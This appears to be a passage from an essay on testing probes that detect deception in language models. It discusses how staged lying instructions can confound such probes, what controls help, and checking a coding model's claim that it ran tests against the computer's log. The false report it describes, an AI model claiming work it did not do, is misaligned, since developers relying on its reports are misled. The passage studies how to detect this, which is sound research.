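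Staged examples have clear labels, and a probe that works on many unrelated kinds of staged deception has probably found something they have in common. But that common feature may be the staging itself, so it is debatable whether staged examples make a valid test. Suppose half the conversations in a test contain an instruction to lie and the other half an instruction to be honest. A probe that detects only the instruction scores 100% on this test but misses every lie told without an instruction. Testing it on more conversations with such instructions would not reveal this flaw, just as testing at another hospital does not reveal reliance on chest drains.

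Better controls can separate some of these explanations. A researcher can include conversations in which the model is told to lie but answers truthfully, and others in which it writes false sentences for a character in a play. A probe for deception should flag neither. A researcher can also train a model to conceal a particular fact, and so know the truth even though the conversation contains no instruction to lie. But this training may change the activations in ways that untrained deception would not.

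Waiting for real cases avoids having to stage them, but labelling becomes a problem again. The cases that people agree on are likely to be the most conspicuous, as with defects that inspectors have already found.

Detecting false reports is a narrower task than detecting deception, and it is easier to test. When a language model that writes software reports that it has run the tests, a developer can check the computer's log to see whether it did. The developer can therefore label reports from real use as true or false without determining what the model represented internally. These labels don't establish whether the model was deceptive, but a company that relies on the reports needs to catch false ones whatever their cause.
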